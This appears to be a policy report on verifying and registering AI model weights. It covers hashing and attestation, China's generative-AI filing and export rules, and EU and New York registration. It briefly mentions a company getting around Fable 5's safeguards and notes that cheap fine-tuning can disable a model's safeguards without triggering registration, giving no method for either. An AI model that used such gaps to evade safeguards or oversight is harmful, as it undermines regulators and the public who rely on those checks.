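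An attestation for Composer 2 would have let customers verify that they were getting the file whose hash Cursor had published. They could not have used it to check for a link to Kimi, because a retrained model's hash has no connection to its parent's. But attestation could work well with a private audit. An auditor would compare Cursor's weights with those of Kimi and other likely parents, then sign a finding that included the hash of Cursor's weights. The server would then prove to each customer that it was running the file named in the finding. Cursor could keep its weights secret, and an agency that had to avoid certain models would have stronger evidence than a supplier's assurance.

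Parts of this already exist. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from Apple devices, has worked on a similar principle since 2024. The devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre chips can sign a report on their own firmware, but other software has to measure the weights. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, want to extend the main processor's protection to the graphics chip (GPU), which does most of a model's calculations. Their system already hashes weights on the GPU, but they say it will gain hardware attestation only with TDX Connect, a forthcoming Intel technology.

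### The time it takes to hash a large model

Hashing a model of this size on an ordinary processor is slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds, or about 0.25 GB per second if each weight takes up four bytes. At that speed, a 100 GB model would take nearly seven minutes; Spoczynski and Melara say it takes several. A model with Composer 2's trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would take about 70 minutes, though a host can shorten this by hashing several files at once.

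A host that checks each model only once, when it arrives, can tolerate this delay. The delay matters more if the host checks the weights every time a server loads them, which Gan and Ghodsi recommend because an insider could alter the stored copy. Also, if the main processor hashes the weights and then copies them to the GPU, someone with enough access could change them on the way.

Sentry therefore hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. The usual hashing method works through a file from start to finish, and each step depends on the one before, so most of the GPU's thousands of small processors would be idle. Sentry can instead use a Merkle tree. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes them all at the same time, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. Eight blocks need 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 hashes. If one block later changes, only its own hash and the three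 above it need recalculating.

Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry authenticates models up to 269 times as fast as a system that uses the main processor. At that ratio, the slowest GPT2-XL case would take about a tenth of a second instead of 26 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte. They also say that GPUs read their memory at 1 TB per second or more, and at 1 TB per second, reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond. Their claim would therefore require hashing data as fast as the GPU can read it, so it needs independent measurement. Even a much lower speed would make it practical to check a model every time it loads.

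A Merkle tree gives a different value from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the host can compare the result only with a signature made by the same method. Publishers would have to provide that signature. The check also fails if the host converts the weights to another number format while loading them.

Sentry can also hash each layer separately, which Gan and Ghodsi suggest for fine-tuning that changes some layers and leaves others frozen. The layer hashes could serve as a quick lineage test too, since an identical hash for a large layer is practically proof of copying. They wouldn't have helped with Composer 2, because Cursor updated every weight.

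Both systems mainly protect an honest host against tampered files. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the check is trustworthy, and suggest secure hardware on the GPU for cases where that assumption doesn't hold. A regulator who suspects the host would also need attestation from that hardware.

### Chips that would run only approved weights

With an attested server, the customer decides what to do about an unexpected hash. A more ambitious proposal would put that decision in the hardware. The chip maker would store a regulator's public key in every chip. When a program loaded a model, the chip would hash the weights, look for an approval of that hash signed by the regulator, and stop if there wasn't one. Phones and game consoles already do something similar with software.

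| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Signatures on published weights | In use at NVIDIA and a few others |
| Attestation of the software on a server | In use |
| Hashing weights on the GPU | Prototypes by Gan and Ghodsi and by Spoczynski and Melara |
| Hardware attestation of weights on the GPU | Planned by Spoczynski and Melara, dependent on TDX Connect |
| Chips that refuse weights without an approved signature | Proposal only |

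A phone's operating system can detect when it is starting a program, but a GPU multiplies tables of numbers and cannot distinguish weights from weather forecast data. The program would have to declare which numbers were weights, and a dishonest developer could write it to declare them as something else. To prevent that, the chip would have to accept only approved programs, which would put everyone who writes software for GPUs under the regulator's control.

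Training is also a difficulty because weights change at every step, so no one can sign them in advance. Cursor's reinforcement learning sent new weights to the machines running the model while they were in the middle of a task. Chips that ran only approved weights would have made that impossible, so developers would need an exemption for training, and anyone with an exempt machine could use it to run any model. As with any allowlist, every fine-tune and quantized copy would also need its own approval.

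Chips already in use that lack the check can't perform it unless their design allows for a suitable update and their owners install it. Owners who wanted to run unapproved models would decline the update or disconnect the machine. New rules for chip makers would therefore take effect slowly in data centres, as operators replaced their equipment, and would raise the price of second-hand chips that could still run any model. The rules might never apply to Huawei's Ascend chips, which neither the US nor the EU controls.

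The proposed lock on data-centre chips would not restrict smaller models. The 4-bit version of Mistral-7B runs on an ordinary computer, and Willison describes running a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on his laptop. The lock could eventually restrict a model the size of Kimi K2.5, whose weights take up about 520 GB even at four bits each and need a large, expensive machine to run at a useful speed.

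Most such machines belong to companies that a regulator can find and inspect. A company willing to follow the rules could run an ordinary program that checks for a signed approval before loading a model, and wouldn't need a new kind of chip. For companies that might lie about running the check, a regulator could demand attestations, which would expose an unapproved model without requiring every GPU to block one.

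## China's filing system for generative AI services

China uses a filing system rather than special chips to control which AI products its public can use. Companies must file many of their services with the government, and some app stores check that they have done so. The system works as an allowlist whose entries describe companies and products rather than weight files.

### Who has to file

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering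 it to the public are exempt. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain in *平衡与发展* that the CAC made this exemption explicit after public comments on an earlier draft. The exemption spares developers much of the compliance burden while they are still building a model.

Article 17 requires filing only for public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", as two other lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. Roughly, these are services that could influence what people think or move them to act together. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under rules that China introduced in 2022 for recommendation systems.

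Separate rules on "deep synthesis" (artificially generated text, voices and images) extend algorithm filing to companies that supply the technology to other businesses, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). An inference host may therefore have to file even if it serves only other businesses.

A provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC announces completed filings every month or two. The usual length of a review is unclear.

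### What the security assessment covers

China's market regulator, SAMR, and its standards agency published a national standard for generative AI services in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The standard, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (SAMR, 2025), has about five pages of requirements for the training data, the model and the safeguards around the service. An appendix of about 13 pages contains suggested methods for assessing a service against them.

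The standard replaced a non-binding technical document on the same three subjects, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards had issued in February 2024. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, 贾 argued that the earlier document's effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside evaluators chose to use it. The 2025 standard is more detailed and includes, for example, procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, with a note doubting that China can enforce the stricter parts, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

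That speed also limits assessments, which apply only to the version tested. A provider may be running a different version a few months later.

### Filing and registration

A company whose product uses a model that has already been through national filing can follow a simpler process and register the product with the local cyberspace office. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) describes these products as applications or functions that call a filed model directly, through an API or by other means.

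The latest totals are CAC figures cited in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026), and they include the additions of September and October 2026. The February totals below are MLex's end-of-2025 figures plus the new entries in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The 2024 totals are MLex's end-of-2025 figures minus the additions made in 2025.

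| End of | Services with a national filing | Applications with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. In 2025, local offices registered 330 applications and 446 services completed national filing. In the first ten months of 2026, the figures were 520 and 497. More of the market therefore consists of products built on someone else's model, and the authorities rely on their earlier review of that model for these products.

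The totals don't correspond to the number of Chinese AI models or companies, according to ABC Color. Local officials use the terms "model" and "service" loosely. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) claims over 200 "registered large models" for the city, or 30 per cent of the national total. Thirty per cent of the 748 services counted by the CAC is 224, so the city is almost certainly counting the same filings.

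Some recent entries are for AI that runs on a phone. In September the CAC announced three, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, and etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) lists them by product name. If the model's weights are on the phone, an outsider might be able to examine them, but for most services the weights stay on the provider's servers.

### What an entry identifies

The CAC's separate register of algorithms shows what the public can learn from an entry. 站长之家's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息 小米大语言模型算法等在列* reproduces a batch from February 2024. This is the entry for a language model from the phone maker vivo, with the description shortened:

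| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | vivo BlueLM large-model algorithm |
| Role | Service provider |
| Company | vivo Mobile Communication |
| Products | Two apps, Xiao V Assistant and Qianxun |
| Main use | Answers questions; writes, rewrites, summarises and translates text; writes code |
| Filing number | 网信算备441901878155001230023号 |

The only other columns are a serial number and a space for remarks. There is no column for a hash, version number, file size or parent model. A company in Cursor's position could have filed Composer 2 under its own name, and the columns would not have shown its connection to Kimi.

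The filing number doesn't identify the weights either, and nobody could calculate it from a weight file. The scanning app CamScanner has three algorithms in the same batch, and their 21-digit numbers differ only in the last two digits. Hashes of three different files would not share their first 19 digits, so the earlier digits evidently identify the company or the filing.

According to *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025), from 人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily's website, a generative AI product already on the market must show which filed or registered service it uses, either in a prominent place or on its details page. It must give the model's name and the filing or registration number.

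A filing therefore identifies a company and its service, and the model only by name. It is not known whether providers also give the regulator a hash privately. If they do, an app store or inference host can't use it for checks unless the regulator shares it. Chinese scholars have also criticized the older algorithm filings as vague. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025) argues that the rules don't make clear what a filing must contain and that the public can see too little of it.

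An app store that checks only an app's displayed model name and number against the register will approve an app that sends its users' questions to an undisclosed fine-tune of the filed model. The store could get better evidence by sending the same questions to the app and to the filed model's API, then comparing the answers with a statistical test like the one Gao, Liang and Guestrin used on American hosts. But the answers might also differ because the app adds its own instructions to each question, which the rules may well allow.

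### When a filed model changes

Article 17 also requires providers to follow the procedures for changing and cancelling a filing, but it is unclear which changes to a model's weights require a change to the filing. A provider might fine-tune its model every few weeks and keep the name, or replace it with a new generation. An app that switches from one filed model to another would have to display a different name and number. Fine-tuning a model without renaming it would not change the display, so the authorities would probably learn of it only from the provider or from a change in the model's answers.

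It is also unclear whether the simpler registration is enough for a company that downloads the open weights of a filed model, fine-tunes them and runs the result on its own machines. This might count as using a filed model "by other means", or the company might need a national filing of its own. If registration is enough, a model with weakened safeguards could benefit from its parent's security assessment.

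Requiring a separate filing for every new set of weights would remove the doubt, but it would create far more work than the system handles now. Only 133 services completed national filing in September and October 2026. A national AI law may settle some of this. China's economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up the drafting, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

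### What app stores and platforms check

App stores were enforcing AI rules before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app-store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT. According to 解 and 赵, it told the developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

The authorities have since put more pressure on platforms. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models, among other problems. Shanghai's cyberspace office directed 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products and the advertisements and tutorials for them. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 2,700 AI agents and acted against more than 1,400 accounts for various breaches.

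The CAC began a four-month campaign in April 2026. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for the first phase, starting with companies that hadn't filed or registered their models. In July, the CAC announced that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The state news agency's site, 新华网, carried the statement as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

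That total covers every kind of violation, including weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated material, so it doesn't show how many products were unfiled. It also doesn't show how many unfiled services escaped notice.

The same statement has the clearest example of a check by an intermediary. Huawei added a special review to its app store to check whether a generative AI service has completed its filing and labels its output. This is quick and easy, but it covers only products that go through the store, and a developer can offer the same chatbot on a website. Alibaba reported improvements to its "digital fingerprint" matching, but it uses these fingerprints to find prohibited content, not to identify model weights as modelDNA does.

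### Publishing weights without a service

A developer who only posts weights for download probably doesn't have to file under the Interim Measures. Article 2 covers services that generate content for the public, and a weight file generates nothing until somebody runs it. The exemption for research and development supports this reading. However, Article 2 doesn't mention downloads, so the conclusion rests on interpretation.

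Anyone who runs a model's weights in a public chatbot is providing a service and may have to file. The same could apply to a model hub that lets visitors try a model in their browsers. Two hubs with identical copies of the weights could then have different obligations, depending on what they offer besides the file.

It is unclear how Chinese hubs such as ModelScope handle this, or whether they ask uploaders for a filing number. The hubs do receive official attention. Poor safety management of open-source models was another of the campaign's seven targets in April 2026, and the first phase led to the removal of nine open-source datasets. The published results include no figure for open-weight models.

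Until recently, China placed no general limit on releasing weights worldwide. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met leading AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted in response that the government already had the power to block open releases and evidently had not considered them dangerous enough to block.

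### The export proposal of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm JT&N, stresses that the list was still a draft on 17 November. However, a temporary rule took effect immediately, requiring companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Licensing a model's weights for use abroad counts as an export.

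The draft would require an export licence for the core technology of the most advanced large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three criteria, any one of which is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, which here means weights.
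- The model is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of its performance, usage, safety or other qualities.

A host could calculate the number of weights from the tensor shapes in the file's header. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and warns that developers could design models to stay just below it. Someone could also prune a larger model until it fell below the threshold.

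The file doesn't record how much computing went into training. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A host might work out N from the file and its configuration, but it would have to take the developer's word for D. The formula also shows why this threshold is so high for a mixture of experts. A model that uses 32 billion weights per token, as Kimi K2.5 does, would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach it. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ operations and put the largest at about a fifth of that.

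Rankings of the top ten models often differ and change as new models appear, so the same file could need a licence one month but not the next.

JT&N explains that the draft would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", with some exceptions. One exception applies if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets other conditions. Inspecting the weights could not establish this proportion. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the two-trillion threshold as applying only to models trained on important data, but JT&N and ChinaTalk both treat size and data as separate grounds for control.

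The proposal restricts open weights less than these criteria suggest. In answers to reporters, reprinted as IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for companies that open-source their AI technology and said the proposal excludes anything already in the public domain. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through an API or app without an export licence, because the weights would stay where they were.

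The exclusion for public technology would be simple to apply to an exact copy of a released model, since the hashes would match. It would be harder to apply to a fine-tuned model. A company might argue that its model is only a modified version of public weights, and a lineage test could confirm that the model derives from them, but the test couldn't show whether fine-tuning had added a capability that the draft restricts.

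For now, exporters decide for themselves whether they need to register. According to ChinaTalk, the form has fields for the recipient, the technology's code, the end use and the level of secrecy, and for an explanation if there is no contract, which may be meant for open releases. These details describe a transfer, so a foreign hub couldn't use them to confirm that the weights it received were the registered file.

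Registration hasn't stopped open releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a state-media account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ChinaTalk suggests that other developers now have a reason to publish large models before the final list takes effect.

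Alibaba, by contrast, released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, Ding and Anderson reported in November in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The timing suggests that Alibaba was responding to the draft, but it had already kept its top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

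## Registration in the European Union and the United States

China's filing system determines which AI products a company may offer the public, and app stores help enforce it. The European Union and New York State have lighter systems. Developers must notify the EU of their largest models, and from January 2027 the biggest developers must be registered with New York. Neither system requires hosts to check anything, though an American proposal from 2023 would have.

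### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose about their models. Hadfield was an outside policy adviser to OpenAI at the time. The paper compared its proposal to the registration required of companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens before they can operate.

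Their registry would cover models slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would keep the weights and training data themselves. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers and service providers could ask a developer for proof of registration.

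A fuller design followed from McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*. It isn't an independent endorsement, because Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. As an example, they suggest registering any model that meets at least one of four conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- The developer trained it on at least 10¹⁴ tokens (100 trillion).
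- It uses at least 10¹² weights (a trillion) for each token.
- The developer used at least 10²³ operations, and the model either trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has proved able to help people work in one.

A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public, but not before training it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights, but they point out that developers don't yet know a model's abilities at that stage and never release many of their experiments.

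Developers also produce many versions of each model. GPT-3 started as eight models and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. The design is modelled on a practice of the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register different strengths of the same medicine together. A developer would register a family of models and describe its most capable members in full. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded them by, for example, 20 per cent in size, computing, training data or a dangerous ability. If the largest model in a family had 100 billion weights, a similar version with 110 billion would only need to be listed by name, while one with 125 billion would need a full entry. After two years, the developer would have to start a new family.

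Each full entry would include the company's legal details, the model's family and version names, and whether the weights are public. It would also give the number of weights, the amount of computing used, the amount and types of training data, a general description of the architecture, and any test results. The government would keep most of this confidential. Developers who failed to register could face fines based on their turnover, but the main pressure to register would come from customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before using it.

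### Notice or licence

A notice system requires developers to inform the authority before they go ahead, while a licensing system requires them to get its permission. McKernon and colleagues want only a notice system for now, because AI safety tests aren't reliable enough to base licensing decisions on.

The 2023 proposal also describes a notice system, but it could work much like a licensing system. A developer who gave false or inadequate information could lose its registration, and then nobody could legally use the model. The office could therefore take a model off the market for a poor disclosure, although it couldn't refuse to register one for being dangerous. The developer could stop serving a model that customers use through an API, but if the weights were public, every host would have to find and remove its copies.

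A registry could also make licensing easier to introduce later. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposed registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licences and compulsory off switches among the measures it could support. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a step towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it. A developer who opposes licensing therefore has some reason to oppose a registry, even if registering is easy.

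### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". This includes risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the risk of people losing control of the model.

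Under Article 52 of the Act, the provider (usually the developer) must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include enough information to show that the model qualifies. The provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model, but the Commission can later demand changes or order the provider to withdraw it.

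Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list doesn't have to include hashes or any other description of the files. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation covering the architecture and the number of weights. This documentation gives the authorities a rough description of a model, but it isn't part of the public list.

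Developers of open-weight models can skip most of the technical documentation if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights with information about the architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines clarify these conditions, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so developers must notify the Commission of those even if anyone can download them. A model like Kimi K2.5 would reach the EU's threshold after about 52 trillion training tokens, by the formula used above for China's export threshold.

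### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, with legal duties of their own, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). This is a case-by-case judgement, but the Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

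For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose this model uses 100 billion weights for each token, which means its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. The table lists the estimated computing needed for several modifications.

| Modification | Extra operations | Share of the original | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, using a million tokens of calibration text | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000002% | No |
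| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% | No |
| Further training on 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | 3% | No |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% | Yes |

The first row assumes that running a model on a text takes a third as much computing as training on it. The rounding adds very little computing, and it's doubtful that quantization counts as training. A simple merge also needs only a few operations per weight. The third row is the amount of further training Meta gave CodeLlama. Nearly every derivative on a hub would therefore fall below the threshold.

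Cursor's Composer 2 is an exception. Cursor says that its own training of the model used about nine times as much computing as the EU threshold. If Cursor offers the model in Europe, the company is probably the provider of a new model under the guidelines.

Many people who modify open-weight models don't know how much computing the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that they can use fixed thresholds instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these are a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Training a model with seven billion weights on about 800 billion tokens would reach the lower threshold.

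Someone who modifies a model and becomes a provider normally has to document only the changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, they take on all the duties that come with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission.

The weakness of this test is that the amount of computing used to change a model doesn't measure how dangerous the change is. McKernon and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually needs far less computing than the original training but can change a model's behaviour disproportionately. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would be more than enough to disable a model's safeguards, but that is only about 1/5,500 of the threshold in the example.

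The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* adds that the guidelines aren't binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. But the Commission would have to decide separately about each model, and the authorities would first have to find the model and identify its uploader. A host will therefore never find most derivatives on the EU's list, even if they are closely related to a listed model.

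### New York registers developers

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish certain information about these models and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies, have to register.

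A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the system's costs. The statement must include:

- the company's name and every name under which it does business
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its principal owners
- three people the authorities can contact.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. The office in charge publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The law doesn't require the statement to describe the model or even name it. The office can ask for more information, so it could require hashes without a new law.

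The law doesn't give the office a general power to reject a developer's models as unsafe, so this too is a notice system. But it is stricter than a simple request for information because companies must file to operate in the state. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and $3 million for later ones, which might deter a company more.

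New York's online registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* had reported in September 2026 that registration would begin that month. Companies file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has told large developers to register by 1 January, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

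Developers of frontier models must separately publish a report on their own websites when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report includes the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Posting weights for download counts as a release, because the law covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. The law doesn't require the report to include a hash, although a report that accompanies posted weights would be a natural place for one. Large developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so the threshold can differ between companies.

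New York is less likely than the EU to count someone as a developer for fine-tuning another company's model. Its definition covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a frontier model. Someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens appears to fall well short of that threshold. Still, the National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune or substantially modify models to check whether the law applies.

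Inference hosts also appear to be exempt. The duty to file a statement applies only to large frontier developers, so a host that had trained no large frontier model would have nothing to file. One clause on penalties could be read to include hosts, because it refers to "any person" who operates such a model without a filed statement.

### Federal notice and proposed licences

The United States briefly had a federal notice requirement. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McKernon and colleagues found that no model had reached that level when they wrote. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

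The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come closer to a licence. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and developers couldn't deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part. The department could ask for the model's weights, which would let it compute hashes and give them to hosts.

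*Check Before Launch*, a 2026 memo from the American think tank Third Way, also argues for compulsory testing before release. It says that developers can leave the current voluntary arrangement at any time, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, has a budget of only $15 million. The memo describes an export-control order of 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Third Way objects that officials acted without a systematic assessment.

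The government evidently didn't need a registry to stop people from using Fable 5. It knew which company to contact, and Anthropic controlled access to the model. A similar order against an open-weight model would have to reach every host with a copy, and the hosts would need a way to recognise the model.

### Could a host match an entry with a file?

The table compares the four systems on this point. For the two proposals, it covers what developers would submit, most of which the public wouldn't see.

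| System | What an entry identifies | What a host could compare with a file | Hash required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | A model, by description | Its size, if the office shared it | No |
| McKernon and colleagues | A company, a model family and its versions | Number of weights and layers, if the office shared them | Not among the items they list |
| EU list | A model with systemic risk | Its name | No |
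| New York list | A company | Nothing | No |

The technical details in the 2024 design would help a host to reject some false claims. If the entry described a model with 60 layers and the file had 32, the file couldn't be the registered model. Matching details would be much weaker evidence that the two were the same, because independently trained models can have the same architecture. The design also allows a 10 per cent error in the number of weights, so a model reported as having a trillion could have 950 billion.

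An exact match requires a hash, which the developer could easily submit with the version's name and its own signing identity.

A hash would also let hosts check files against a confidential registry. A host would send a file's hash to the office, which would reply only whether the file was registered. No one would need to reveal the model's training methods or data. But the office would need to keep out false entries, because a registered hash would make a file look trustworthy.

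If the office didn't recognise the hash, the host would still have to find out whether the model needed to be registered. It could often tell from the file headers. A model with seven billion weights would need about 2,400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly 150 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the model trained on the most data in McKernon and colleagues' 2024 figures. The host could therefore safely assume that a small language model was below the threshold. It couldn't assume this for McKernon and colleagues' threshold of 10²³ operations in high-risk fields, which the same model would reach after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

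### Burden and secrecy

Registration takes time, and a company might delay a model's release while it gathers the information. To limit the work, McKernon and colleagues propose high thresholds, one entry for each model family and two updates a year rather than quarterly reports, which they consider excessive. Few companies can afford to train a model above the thresholds, and those that can already have most of the required information, so the burden on developers would probably be modest.

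The burden on hosts could be greater. If the law banned the use of unregistered models, as both proposals suggest, a hub would have to deal with every file it couldn't match. Hugging Face added 100,000 models a month in 2025. At that rate, if headers and hashes left 1 per cent unresolved, its staff would have to examine 1,000 models a month. A host that faced heavy penalties might find it cheaper to refuse all unfamiliar models, including many that didn't need to be registered.

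Developers also worry about secrecy. A registry that held details of their most advanced models would be an attractive target for competitors and foreign governments. Hadfield and colleagues therefore wouldn't collect the weights, and McKernon and colleagues ask only for a general description of the architecture and don't require the sources of the training data. These limits are sensible, but they make an entry less useful for identifying a model. Adding a hash of the weights would fix that without revealing anything a thief could use.

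Registering only companies avoids most of these problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers and not particular models. New York's registration system fits this approach. Companies don't have to file again for every new version, and officials can still find the people responsible for a model. This is a reasonable way to supervise developers, but it doesn't help a host identify an unlabelled file.

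### Foreign developers and derivatives

A foreign developer with no office in the country may ignore the law. Hadfield and colleagues expect that most companies that comply will mean no harm, but they argue that registration would still help by drawing attention to those that don't register. The ban on using unregistered models would also put pressure on foreign developers through their customers. An American company that buys access to a model can ask its supplier for proof of registration and choose another supplier if there is none.

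That argument is weaker for open weights. A user can download them without signing a contract, and a third party may have uploaded the copy. The government would then depend on hubs and inference hosts to enforce the ban, and these services would need to recognise a model whose developer had never submitted a hash. The authorities could compute hashes from the public files, but a file with any change would no longer match its hash.

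Some foreign developers don't have to register. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest released Chinese model used twice the training compute of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only a fifth of New York's threshold. The developer would have to notify the Commission if it offered the model in Europe, but New York would require nothing, even if hosts in the state ran the model for millions of people.

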